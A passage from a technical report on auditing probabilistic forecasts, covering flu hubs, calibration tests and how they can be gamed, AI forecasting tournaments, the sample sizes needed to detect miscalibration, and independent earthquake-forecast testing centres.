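FluSight, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects influenza forecasts, mainly of hospital admissions over the next few weeks. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the similar COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the CDC in 2020. Each week, teams upload a dated file to a public repository. A typical file gives 23 quantiles for each place and week, which form a median and 11 intervals, such as the ranges that should contain the outcome 50% and 95% of the time. The organisers combine the entries into an ensemble, which FluSight does by taking the median of the teams' numbers.

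The hubs score these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), a proper scoring rule for which lower is better. Take an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome is y, then:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

For a forecast with median m and K intervals:

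WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ(α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

A forecaster pays for every interval's width and pays again when the outcome falls outside it. The penalty per unit of distance is 4 for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 100 admissions. The cautious one states a 50% interval of 90–115 and a 95% interval of 70–150. The confident one states 97–103 and 90–110. If hospitals then admit 120 patients, the cautious forecaster's interval scores are 25 + 4 × 5 = 45 and 80, so the WIS is (10 + 11.25 + 2)/2.5 = 9.3. Other outcomes give:

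| Actual admissions | Cautious forecaster's WIS | Confident forecaster's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 9.3 | 15.6 |
| 180 | 57.3 | 75.6 |

The WIS is measured in admissions, so large states and bad seasons dominate the total. It also needs a baseline, and FluSight's roughly carries the latest figure forward. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

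Evaluators also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that the FluSight ensemble's 50% intervals contained 50% of outcomes in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, as they should, but its 90% intervals contained only 86% in the first season and 76% in the second. A hospital planning for a bad week relies on the outer intervals, so the accuracy of the 50% intervals would have helped it little. In the two earlier seasons, the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals also fell as it forecast further ahead.

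The same paper describes Influpaint, an AI model of the kind that generates images, which forecasts by filling in the missing part of a partly observed flu season. Its total WIS was 6% lower than the ensemble's in 2023–24 and 19% lower in 2024–25, and its 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes in both seasons. These scores would have ranked it fifth of 32 and eighth of 42. Influpaint looks promising, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the ensemble's, because it produced its forecasts retrospectively and the ensemble's were live. Influpaint's figures are also for what the paper calls "optimal conditions".

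### Missed weeks and revised data

A team must submit forecasts from the same model every week for 13 weeks to appear in the Quest's ranking for that period. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026) notes that teams could email their forecasts if a technical problem made them miss the deadline. A delay of a day or two gives little advantage when the target is 19 days away, but the same leniency would ruin a registry of next-day predictions. The board discussed allowing one missed week per period, as similar competitions do, but ECMWF couldn't introduce this in the first edition.

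The epidemic hubs let teams skip weeks, which makes simple averages unfair because a team that skips the peak of an epidemic avoids the hardest forecasts. Evaluators often correct for this by comparing two models only on the forecasts both made. They take the ratio of the two models' average weighted interval scores, repeat this for every pair and combine the ratios. This removes most of the advantage of skipping hard weeks, but it doesn't measure how a model would have done in the weeks it skipped.

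Hospitals correct their reports after first publication, so a forecast can score well against one version of the data and badly against another. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* scores FluSight forecasts against the data as they stood on 19 July 2025. The Quest uses the first release of the reanalysis. Either choice is reasonable if the resolver makes it in advance. Retrospective tests are also too easy when the model's inputs are revised figures, because live forecasters had only the preliminary ones. Outcome data can also stop arriving, as some did when the United States paused mandatory hospital reporting in May 2024. A registry should name a substitute source or state that such questions will go unscored.

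### Why a calibrated forecaster may know nothing

Coverage and calibration are easy to achieve without knowledge. A forecaster can get perfect 90% coverage by giving "zero to a billion admissions" as the 90% interval in nine weeks out of ten and "exactly minus one" in the tenth. The earlier forecaster who states a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

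That forecaster at least knows the local climate. It turns out that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even that.

The British statistician Philip Dawid started this line of work in 1982 with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He proved that a forecaster that has a full set of beliefs about a sequence of events, and updates them by Bayes' rule, must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. The forecaster expects the difference between each outcome and its stated probability to be zero on average, whatever has happened so far. The running total of these differences therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It typically grows like the square root of the number of days, so the average error shrinks to zero. The argument also works for any subset of days chosen by a rule that uses only past information, such as the days on which the forecast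 is 30%.

A forecaster whose beliefs match the true probabilities will be calibrated, so the test is fair to an informed forecaster. But two forecasters with contradictory beliefs will both be certain of passing. A Bayesian predictor's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated. This matters for a system like LawZero's, whose training target is a Bayesian posterior.

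A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by randomising its forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), as *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) recounts. A forecaster who never randomises can't be sure of becoming calibrated, because an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points. Randomising defeats this adversary, who may know the method and all past forecasts but not today's random draw.

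A simpler version, which Foster published in 1999, works roughly like this. The forecaster divides the scale into bands of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and tracks the percentage of days given to each band on which it rained. If a band is unused, or its percentage is within its limits, the forecaster chooses that band. Otherwise, every band has been too low or too high. The bottom band must have been too low, because it can't have rained on fewer than 0% of its days. By the same reasoning, the top band must have been too high. So somewhere on the scale, a band that has been too low is just below one that has been too high.

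Say these are 20–30% and 30–40%, which meet at 30%. Suppose the lower band has had 5 more rainy days than 30% of its days, and the upper band has had 5 fewer. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them. If it rains, either the lower band's error rises to 5.7 or the upper band's falls to 4.3. If it stays dry, either the lower band's error falls to 4.7 or the upper band's rises to 5.3. The average change is zero in both cases, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the weather. When the two errors differ, the forecaster weights the coin towards the band with the smaller error. The errors grow only by chance, roughly as the square root of the number of days, so they become a negligible fraction of that number.

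Alvaro Sandroni, an economist, showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that no cleverer test will work against this forecaster if it ends on a fixed date and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose such a test passes the informed forecaster at least 95% of the time. The test can be treated as a game in which an adversary picks the outcomes and the forecaster tries to pass. If the adversary had to reveal its strategy first, even a randomised one, the forecaster could work out the true probabilities, state them and pass at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, in a game like this, a player who can randomise does just as well without the other side revealing its strategy. So some randomised method passes at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the true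 probabilities. The proof shows that this method exists but doesn't show that it is easy to compute.

A custodian with a good model can also exploit a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who wants to influence a decision-maker but must stay calibrated. In the long run, the expert can make its reported forecasts less spread out than its true ones, but not more. For example, if a model gives half of a set of compounds a 10% chance of being toxic and the other half 90%, the custodian could enter 50% for all of them and pass the test without revealing which ones are likely to be toxic.

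### Tests that are harder to fool

The simplest reply is to require skill as well as calibration. In Murphy's formula, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's Brier score equals the uncertainty term minus discrimination, so it can't be worse than the score for stating the overall frequency every time. Foster's coin-tossing method will therefore roughly match climatology in the long run, even without access to climate records. A forecaster has to beat climatology by a clear margin for its score to count as evidence, and the baseline must already include trends and other easily obtained information.

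Rival forecasters provide a stronger comparison. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test in 2008, which *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) restates. The test checks how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. On days when Anna says 30% and Ben says 70%, the observed frequency can't match both, so at least one of them fails if such days keep recurring. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass regardless of what the others forecast. However, the test can't separate two ignorant rivals who always agree. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* instead compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcomes by the probability the other gave to them, which amounts to comparing log scores.

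*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test for a single forecaster that rarely rejects the truth and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Earlier results had shown that a forecaster can fool tests that use only the forecasts made along the path events actually took. The forecaster would therefore have to submit a whole theory, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened. By Sandroni's theorem, such a test also can't have a fixed end date, which makes it hard to use in an audit.

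Limits on computing power can also make a test harder to fool. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra showed in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) that passing some quick tests without knowledge would require solving problems thought to be intractable. This makes Sandroni's more exotic strategies less worrying, but it doesn't protect an ordinary calibration test, which anyone can pass by keeping records and randomizing their forecasts.

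One could also offer forecasters a contract whose payment depends on the outcome and hope that only informed forecasters accept it. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) takes this approach, but it also restates a 2007 result that no contract can separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones when expertise means knowing which model of the world is right.

### Sealing a whole batch in advance

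Foster's method uses past errors to make each new forecast, so its guarantee disappears if the custodian has to seal 500 predictions before anyone knows any of the outcomes. If all 500 answers turn out to be yes, a calibrated forecaster must have put nearly all its entries close to 100%, and if they all turn out to be no, close to 0%. The same sealed entries can't meet both conditions, so no method can be relied on to pass for every possible set of answers.

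This protection works only if the custodian doesn't know the outcomes when it seals the batch, and the outcomes should also be largely independent of one another. Suppose all 500 questions depend on whether a laboratory's instrument is faulty, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An informed forecaster will honestly enter 50% for every question, but either all of the events will happen or none will, so the forecaster will fail the calibration test. Sandroni's argument doesn't apply in this case, because it needs a test that informed forecasters pass. If the outcomes are independent, the test is fair to informed forecasters, but his argument still doesn't apply. An adversary who chooses at random between two sets of independent outcomes makes the outcomes dependent, which the independence assumption rules out.

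The custodian must also not know how often the answer is yes overall. If it knows from experience that about 30% of the hypotheses in a field succeed, it can enter 30% for all 500 and be calibrated. This is even easier if the question setter balances the questions so that half the answers are yes. Sealing therefore doesn't remove the need to measure discrimination. The registry must also open every entry, since a custodian that could leave some out could fake almost any record.

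Finally, sealed predictions are weaker evidence of reliability if the custodian submits many batches and sees results in between, because it can use those results to correct later batches. In the Quest, a team submits four weekly rounds before the first target week has finished, but for the rest of a 13-week period it can correct for recent errors, as Lu Peng's method does for temperature and pressure. This is sensible for weather forecasting, but a restricted model that answers one-off scientific questions would get no such corrections, so a record built with weekly feedback could overstate how reliable it would be for its users.

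## Live forecasting tournaments for AI, and how many questions they need

Since 2024, several organisations have asked AI systems to forecast elections, prices, wars and company news alongside skilled humans. Some entrants are companies that keep their systems secret, so outsiders are already judging closed predictors by their live forecasts. The main weakness of these tournaments is that they ask too few questions, so a season often ends with two forecasters' scores too close to tell whether the difference reflects skill or luck.

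### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which sets 500 questions in each round. Half come from the prediction markets and forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates the other half from databases such as Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, which records political violence. Entrants must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench enters a forecast of 50% for any missing answer, so they don't benefit from skipping hard questions.

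ForecastBench turns Brier scores into an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, a perfect forecast scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. The index also adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The Institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

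In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

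"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because a high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that they have answered too few questions to tell them apart. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

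The human record is also old, since the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the Institute extrapolates from there. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

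Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recomputed the market scores from ForecastBench's public data in *The Copier Line*. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those, their Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due, a gap of 0.017 with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own set of questions, with an interval from about 0.006 to 0.040.

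These scores are hard to interpret because the questions came with a market price, taken ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus estimates that copying this price would give an index of 70.9. The Institute's baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still below the estimate for copying it.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, which would otherwise make some entries look better by chance. The comparison puts the entrants at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the market price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price they were given. Still, an auditor who gives a restricted model a strong public forecast should report how much the model adds to it.

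The index can also change when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because ForecastBench rescales it by the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. Their advantage over the market on the questions they were asked stayed at 0.017. A registry should report this advantage because it doesn't depend on what other forecasters were asked.

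### Metaculus's tournaments and cups

The forecasting platform Metaculus writes questions by hand and compares AI forecasters (bots) with Pros, people it has picked for their track records. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a main bot tournament that repeats every four months, with $50,000 in prizes, and a smaller one that repeats every two weeks.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other questions, because choosing them by their scores on the same 99 would have favoured bots that had been lucky. It combined the ten bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the Pros' forecasts into another, mostly by taking the median.

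The head-to-head score is based on the log score. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The 2024 and 2025 results below come from Metaculus (2026), and the summer 2026 results come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

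| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −7 to 6, from the p-value of 0.935 |

The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but it is less clear whether they have caught up with the Pros, because both intervals for 2026 are consistent with a modest advantage for either side. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the margins tended to be larger on the questions the bots won. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

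Metaculus also found that many bots needed recalibrating. Adjusting the stated probabilities with a curve fitted to past results improved the bots' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A custodian could adjust a restricted model's predictions in the same way, so a registry should record whether each entry is the model's own number or an adjusted one.

Humans and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One developer in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours.

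However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the Cup has only about fifty questions a season. With hundreds of entrants, the order at the top depends heavily on luck. The humans who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes that year's tournament results as "more like exhibition results".

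AI models are also hard to tell apart by forecasting skill. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, 2026) tested leading models on live football matches and found that the top and bottom of the ranking were stable, but the middle kept changing and the margins stayed narrow.

Success in these tournaments may not carry over to other kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Scientists routinely ask such questions, for instance whether changing one part of a compound would stop it from binding to its target.

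### Foresight Arena

Each round of Foresight Arena uses about seven heavily traded questions from Polymarket. Entrants submit a commitment to their probabilities before the deadline and reveal them afterwards. A program on a blockchain then calculates each entrant's Brier score and subtracts it from the market's, so a positive result means the entrant beat the market.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), who work for the Dubai company Devnull, publish a simulated leaderboard on which three forecasters labelled with the names of well-known AI models narrowly beat the market. The text accompanying the leaderboard makes clear that it is a simulation, but the introduction states that all the numerical results come from blockchain records. The authors describe the system as live and promise live results in a later revision, but none seem to have been published yet.

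The simulation therefore provides no evidence about any real model, but the statistical analysis behind it gives a way to calculate how many predictions a registry needs.

### Catching an overconfident model

Suppose a model makes many predictions with 90% confidence, and an auditor wants to know whether only 80% of them will come true. The auditor sets a cut-off in advance and calls the model overconfident if the fraction that come true falls below it. A common standard allows a 5% chance of wrongly calling a calibrated model overconfident and requires an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of detecting an overconfident one.

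If each of n independent predictions has probability h of coming true, the fraction that come true varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(h(1−h)/n). This is 0.3/√n for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.4/√n for one that is right 80% of the time.

On a normal curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. To accuse a calibrated model only 5% of the time, the cut-off must be at 0.9 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n. Similarly, 80% of results fall below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the average, so catching the overconfident model 80% of the time needs a cut-off at 0.8 + 0.842 × 0.4/√n. Setting the two equal gives:

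√n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 8.30

n = 69

To tell 90% from a true 85%, the auditor replaces 0.4 with √(0.85 × 0.15), or 0.357, and the gap with 0.05:

√n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 = 15.9

n ≈ 252

So the auditor needs about 70 predictions in the first case and about 250 in the second. Halving the gap almost quadruples the number needed. These figures rely on a normal approximation, and an exact calculation for the first case gives 78. With 78 predictions, the auditor would judge the model miscalibrated if it missed 13 or more. A calibrated model would miss that many 4.5% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy would do so 81% of the time.

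Only predictions at or near 90% count towards these totals. If a tenth of a registry's entries are at that level, it needs about 700 entries to detect the larger error and 2,500 to detect the smaller one. The same 10-point error is harder to detect nearer the middle of the scale, where outcomes vary more, so telling a prediction of 70% from a true rate of 60% takes about 136 predictions at 70%. Very small probabilities are hard to test for a different reason, familiar to earthquake forecasters, which is that the events almost never happen.

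### Showing an edge over a baseline

An auditor may also want to know whether the model beats a baseline, such as a market price. Let b be the baseline's probability for a question, p the model's, and X the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The model's edge on that question is the baseline's squared error minus its own:

(b − X)² − (p − X)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)X

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of X is q(1−q), so the variance of the edge is:

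4q(1−q)(b−p)²

Disagreeing more with the baseline makes the result noisier, and a model that copies the baseline always has an edge of exactly zero.

To detect a true average edge of A with the same 5% error rate and 80% power, A must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n, so:

n = 2.487² × 4q(1−q)(b−p)² / A²

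Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that every event has a 50% chance and that the model always differs from the market by 15 percentage points. The formula then reduces to 0.139/A², where A is the edge. Detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 predictions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392.

Assuming a 50% chance is cautious because it gives the largest variance. If every event had a 90% chance and the disagreements stayed the same, 125 predictions would be enough to detect an edge of 0.02. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, so it underestimates how many are needed if several of them depend on the same election.

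The number of predictions needed also depends on the assumption of a fixed 15-point disagreement with the market. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, its average edge equals the average of (b−p)². An edge of 0.02 then implies a typical disagreement of about 14 points, close to what Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume, while an edge of 0.01 implies only 10 points. The smaller disagreement also reduces the noise, so about 620 predictions would be enough to detect an edge of 0.01. That is roughly twice the number needed for 0.02, rather than four times. The figure of 1,392 applies to a model that disagrees with the market by 15 points and is often wrong to do so. An auditor won't know in advance which kind of model is under test, and so should plan for the larger number.

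A registry could get more evidence per prediction by choosing questions on which the model and the baseline disagree. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also suggest this, but their claim that bold predictions shrink the standard error contradicts their own formula. The noise grows in proportion to the disagreement. The approach can still work because a correct model's edge over the baseline grows faster, with the square of the disagreement.

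The same method shows that the Metaculus seasons had too few questions to detect small gaps reliably. The spring interval implies that the head-to-head score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With 99 questions, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.5 points. If the true gap were the observed 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions, or thirteen seasons of this size, to have the same chance of detecting it.

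Many published claims rest on far too few questions. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, report that a new forecasting method improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214 on 24 past questions. That is a large improvement, but the interval around it still included zero, and they present the result as descriptive only. Metaculus recounts a claim that an AI system beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. If the system's disagreements with the crowd were as large as in the calculation above, confirming an edge of 0.0018 would take about 43,000 questions. Another researcher found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

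### Why ranges and fields multiply the requirement

An auditor usually needs to check more than one stated probability, because a model might be calibrated at 60% and overconfident at 90%, or reliable in chemistry and poor in biology. Each probability range within each field needs its own predictions. Even the 350 predictions in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation leave at most 84 for any of its six subjects. Dividing the 350 into ten probability ranges instead would leave about 35 in each, half of what the auditor needs to tell 90% from 80%.

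Running many tests also makes it more likely that a calibrated model will fail one by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, it fails at least one 40% of the time. The simplest correction is to run each test at the 0.5% level, which replaces 1.645 with 2.576 in the earlier formula and raises the requirement from 69 predictions per range to 123. Ten ranges therefore need at least 1,230 predictions, spread evenly, and the ranges near 50% need more than 123 each. Testing every range separately in five fields makes 50 tests, each needing about 160 predictions, for a total of 8,000.

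A registry can reduce the number of questions it needs by treating a 10% chance that something happens as a 90% chance that it doesn't, which halves the number of probability ranges to check. But a model that overstates every probability could then look calibrated, because its errors at 90% and at 10% would cancel out. The registry would need fewer questions if it instead decided in advance which few ranges and fields matter most, and reported the rest without drawing conclusions from them.

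### Why calibration error looks too large in small samples

In practice, auditors apply Murphy's formula to ranges of probability, often called bins. Some average the absolute gaps between stated probability and observed frequency instead of the squared gaps. Even a perfectly calibrated model will almost never get the ideal score of zero.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 35 predictions at 50%. By chance, the fraction that come true will differ from 50% by an average of nearly 7 percentage points. The gaps in different probability ranges may be in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out when the error is calculated from absolute values or squares. With 350 predictions spread evenly over ten ranges, the model will show an average absolute error of about 5 percentage points.

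The bias in the squared version is easy to calculate. In a range with n predictions, the observed frequency has a variance of p(1−p)/n. Murphy's formula weights this by n/N, where N is the total number of predictions, so each range adds p(1−p)/N. For K ranges:

Expected calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model ≈ K × average p(1−p) / N

If the ranges cover the whole scale evenly, the average of p(1−p) is about 0.17. With ten ranges and 350 predictions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then have an average calibration error of 0.0048. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, the lowest calibration error of any forecaster is 0.0051, which is close to that figure, and the market's is 0.0079. A difference this small could easily be chance, though they treat it as better calibration.

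Measured discrimination is biased upward by almost the same amount. The simulation includes a forecaster that picks its probabilities at random, so its true discrimination is zero, but its measured discrimination is 0.0091. The two biases nearly cancel in the total Brier score, so the total is much safer to compare in small samples than either part. A registry with few predictions could make a model look both worse calibrated and better at discriminating than it is.

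Using fewer ranges reduces the bias but can hide real errors inside each range. An auditor can instead estimate how large the calibration error would be by chance, by simulating random outcomes from the model's stated probabilities thousands of times and calculating the error each time. If the model's actual error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the auditor has good evidence of miscalibration.

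### Checking results as they arrive

The calculations so far assume that the auditor waits for a planned number of results and tests once. But results arrive over months, and both the auditor and the custodian will want to look at them as they come in. If the auditor runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated model rises to about 14%. If the auditor keeps testing without limit, a false accusation is almost certain. A custodian could exploit the same effect by announcing success on the first day that its model appeared to beat the baseline.

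A sequential test allows any number of looks. One kind uses e-values, which work like bets against the model at its own odds. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. For a prediction of 90%, the auditor suspects that the true figure is 80%, and so puts 80% of the stake on the event happening and 20% on it not happening. At the model's odds, a winning bet on the event pays 1/0.9 times the amount placed on it, and a winning bet against it pays 1/0.1. The stake therefore changes as follows:

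Event happens: multiply by 0.8/0.9 = 0.889

Event doesn't happen: multiply by 0.2/0.1 = 2

If the model is right about the 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a stake in a fair game like this has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The auditor can therefore check after every result and call the model overconfident as soon as the stake reaches that level, with at most a 5% chance of a false accusation however long the test runs.

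Suppose 7 of the first 28 predictions at 90% have missed. The stake is 2⁷ × 0.889²¹, or 10.8, which is below 20, so the auditor keeps waiting. If the next event happens, the stake falls to 9.6. If it doesn't, the stake doubles to 21.6 and the auditor can stop. An ordinary test planned for exactly 29 predictions would give a p-value of about 0.006 for 8 misses, well below 0.05, so being free to look at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. Still, if events predicted at 90% actually happen 80% of the time, the stake reaches 20 after about 70 predictions on average, though an unlucky run can take much longer.

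E-values can also combine predictions at different levels. For a prediction of 70% that the auditor suspects is really 60%, the stake is multiplied by 6/7 if the event happens and by 4/3 if it doesn't, and the result carries over to the next prediction. The auditor doesn't have to fill ten separate ranges, but can't tell which range is at fault. The auditor must fix each suspected figure before the outcome is known. An auditor who suspects overconfidence won't catch an underconfident model this way, because the stake will usually shrink.

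The bets are fair only if each stated probability is still right given the results so far. When a custodian seals a whole batch in advance, the model can't update its later predictions, so correlated outcomes could push the stake past 20 even for a calibrated model.

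## Earthquake forecasts run by independent testing centres

In the AI tournaments, entrants run their own systems and submit the answers. Earthquake scientists have gone further by giving their models to an outside body to run. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) grew out of a Californian project whose entrants had to submit five-year forecasts before 1 January 2006. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) reports four testing centres, in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe, with more than 400 models and model versions under test.

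### Handing over the model

Before CSEP, researchers often chose their own regions, periods and magnitude scales, and tested their models on earthquakes they already knew about. Peer review didn't settle the resulting disputes. Under CSEP's rules, everyone agrees in advance on the region, the input data, the tests and the earthquake catalogue that will be used to judge the forecasts. Neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret the catalogue afterwards.

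Modellers submit a single long-term forecast as a table of numbers, but for forecasts that change daily they hand over source code. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in California. The centre installed each group's code, checked that it was stable and ran it every day without the modellers' involvement. Every model received the same catalogue of earthquakes up to midnight UTC and forecast the next 24 hours. Each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes for each 0.1-unit magnitude step in each cell of a 0.1-degree grid. The modellers could not update their parameters during the experiment.

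A custodian that runs its own model could rerun it until it got an answer it liked, switch to a newer version without saying so, or blame a technical fault for a missing forecast. CSEP's arrangement removes these opportunities. Applying it to a restricted AI model would mean letting an outside body run the weights. CSEP also wants to test some forecasts that other organisations produce on their own computers, but Schorlemmer and colleagues warn that undocumented forecasts could be biased.

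The outside body can also make mistakes. Processing failures in California permanently destroyed some forecasts, although the database lists no more than 23 missing days for any model. In New Zealand, an installation problem left two models without results for the aftershocks of a major earthquake in 2010. Modellers should therefore be able to confirm that the installed copy produces the right output before a test begins.

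### Next-day forecasts for California

From August 2007 to August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more struck the test region. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) focuses on 21 of the models. The other six forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more.

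Many of the models belong to two families, Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) and Short-Term Earthquake Probability (STEP). In both, an earthquake raises the expected number of earthquakes nearby, and the increase fades with time.

CSEP tests whether the real earthquakes are consistent with a model's forecast. The number test compares the total number of earthquakes with the range the model implies. The location test simulates many sets of earthquakes from a day's forecast and calculates the fraction that fit the forecast worse than the real ones did. If the model is right, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days.

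| Test | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Number, assuming independent earthquakes | 2 |
| Number, allowing for clusters | 20 |
| Location | 15 |
| Magnitude | about 20 |

The first number test assumes a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently and has a variance equal to its mean. One ETAS model forecast 678 earthquakes, so the standard deviation was √678, or about 26, and the 95% range was roughly 627 to 729. The actual number was 579, so the model failed, even though its forecast was only 17% too high. The same model passed the second test, which uses a negative binomial distribution with a larger variance.

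The headline result therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, an earlier preprint, reported in its abstract that about a quarter of the models had passed the test of earthquake numbers, while the published abstract reports about 95%. The more lenient test is more realistic because earthquakes cluster. But an auditor should choose the test before seeing the results, or a custodian could argue for wider ranges until its model passed.

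A model can also pass its tests over eleven years without having predicted the large earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues examined four major sequences, and every forecast was too low on the day each one began. The forecasts remained too low for the first two days of aftershocks following the largest earthquake, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010. In the two weeks after the other three, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts. The models were much better at forecasting aftershocks and quiet days than the start of a sequence.

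### How linked outcomes reduce the evidence

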